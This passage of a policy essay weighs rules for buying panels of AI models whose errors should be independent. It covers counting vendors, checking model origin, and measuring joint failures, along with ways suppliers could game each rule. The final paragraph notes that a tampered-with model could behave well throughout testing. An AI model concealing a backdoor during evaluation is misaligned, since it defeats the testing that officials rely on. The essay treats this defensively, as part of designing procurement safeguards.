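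A rule about vendors is the simplest to enforce because the buyer needs to know only which developer's model is inside each product, and it can already demand that information in its contracts. Contractors could comply in name only by selling three adapted versions of one open-weight model, much like the relabelled circuit boards Preckshot warned about. The buyer could also evade its own rule by signing a second supplier for a token sum and never using it. To prevent both, the rule should count the developers of the underlying models and require staff to record answers from at least two developers' models for every decision it covers. Even then, the models could make the same mistakes.

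A rule about origin targets the causes of shared mistakes. The buyer would need to know each model's training data, its lineage and how its developer turned it into an assistant. Suppliers could satisfy the rule with differences that hardly matter. Preckshot gives an example from reactors, where engineers once hoped to gain protection by combining circuits that trip when they lose power with circuits that trip when they receive it. In a digital system, one extra instruction can create that difference. An AI developer could similarly list a few unusual datasets while taking most of its training text from the same public internet as everyone else.

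Buyers can't currently apply an origin rule to the leading models, because the American developers keep the details of their training private. An agency could ask for those details in a contract, but a developer with many other customers might refuse, and a contractor that adapts someone else's weights may not know them. Even with full disclosure, the buyer would not know how many errors the models share. For now, a buyer can use information about origin to reject obvious duplicates, but not to certify that the remaining models are independent.

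A rule that limits the measured rate of joint failure addresses shared errors directly, whatever their cause. To apply it, the buyer needs enough questions that resemble its own work, with answers it trusts. To be about 95 percent confident that three models all fail together on no more than 1 percent of such questions, it would need to test them on roughly 300 questions and find no joint failures. Real models may not meet that limit. All 67 of Chen's models failed on the same 5.2 percent of the mathematics problems, so a 1 percent limit on questions that hard would exclude every panel drawn from them, and the buyer could not use their advice at all.

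A ministry could instead choose the best panel available. With eight candidate models, it would run each model once on a test and use the answers to compare all 56 possible trios. It should then check the top-scoring trio on new questions, because the highest of 56 scores on one test will be partly due to luck. Chen's test of possible gain would show whether any method of choosing among the answers could be worth its cost.

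Suppliers could comply in name only by training on the test questions. Closed models run on computers that the ministry doesn't control, so its contract should forbid the developer to keep the questions or train on them, and the ministry should replace the questions regularly. A useless adviser can also lower the all-fail rate. If two good models are both wrong on the same 6 percent of yes-or-no questions, adding a coin toss as a third adviser cuts the rate to 3 percent. The rule should therefore also measure how often officials reach the right answer after comparing the advisers' replies, which a coin toss would not improve.

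American agencies could start counting the errors that different models share. Vought's memo and the Pentagon already require testing, which could include this count without revealing any developer's trade secrets. The count would be out of date whenever a developer replaced its model, so a contract should guarantee that the old and new versions are both available long enough to repeat the test. The 30 days in GSA's drafts would be enough to run 300 questions but not to learn how a new model judges a real crisis.

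Measurement can't replace the other two rules when the buyer fears tampering, because a tampered-with model could behave well throughout the test. The official still needs a second adviser from a developer and a model lineage that the same attacker is unlikely to have corrupted.
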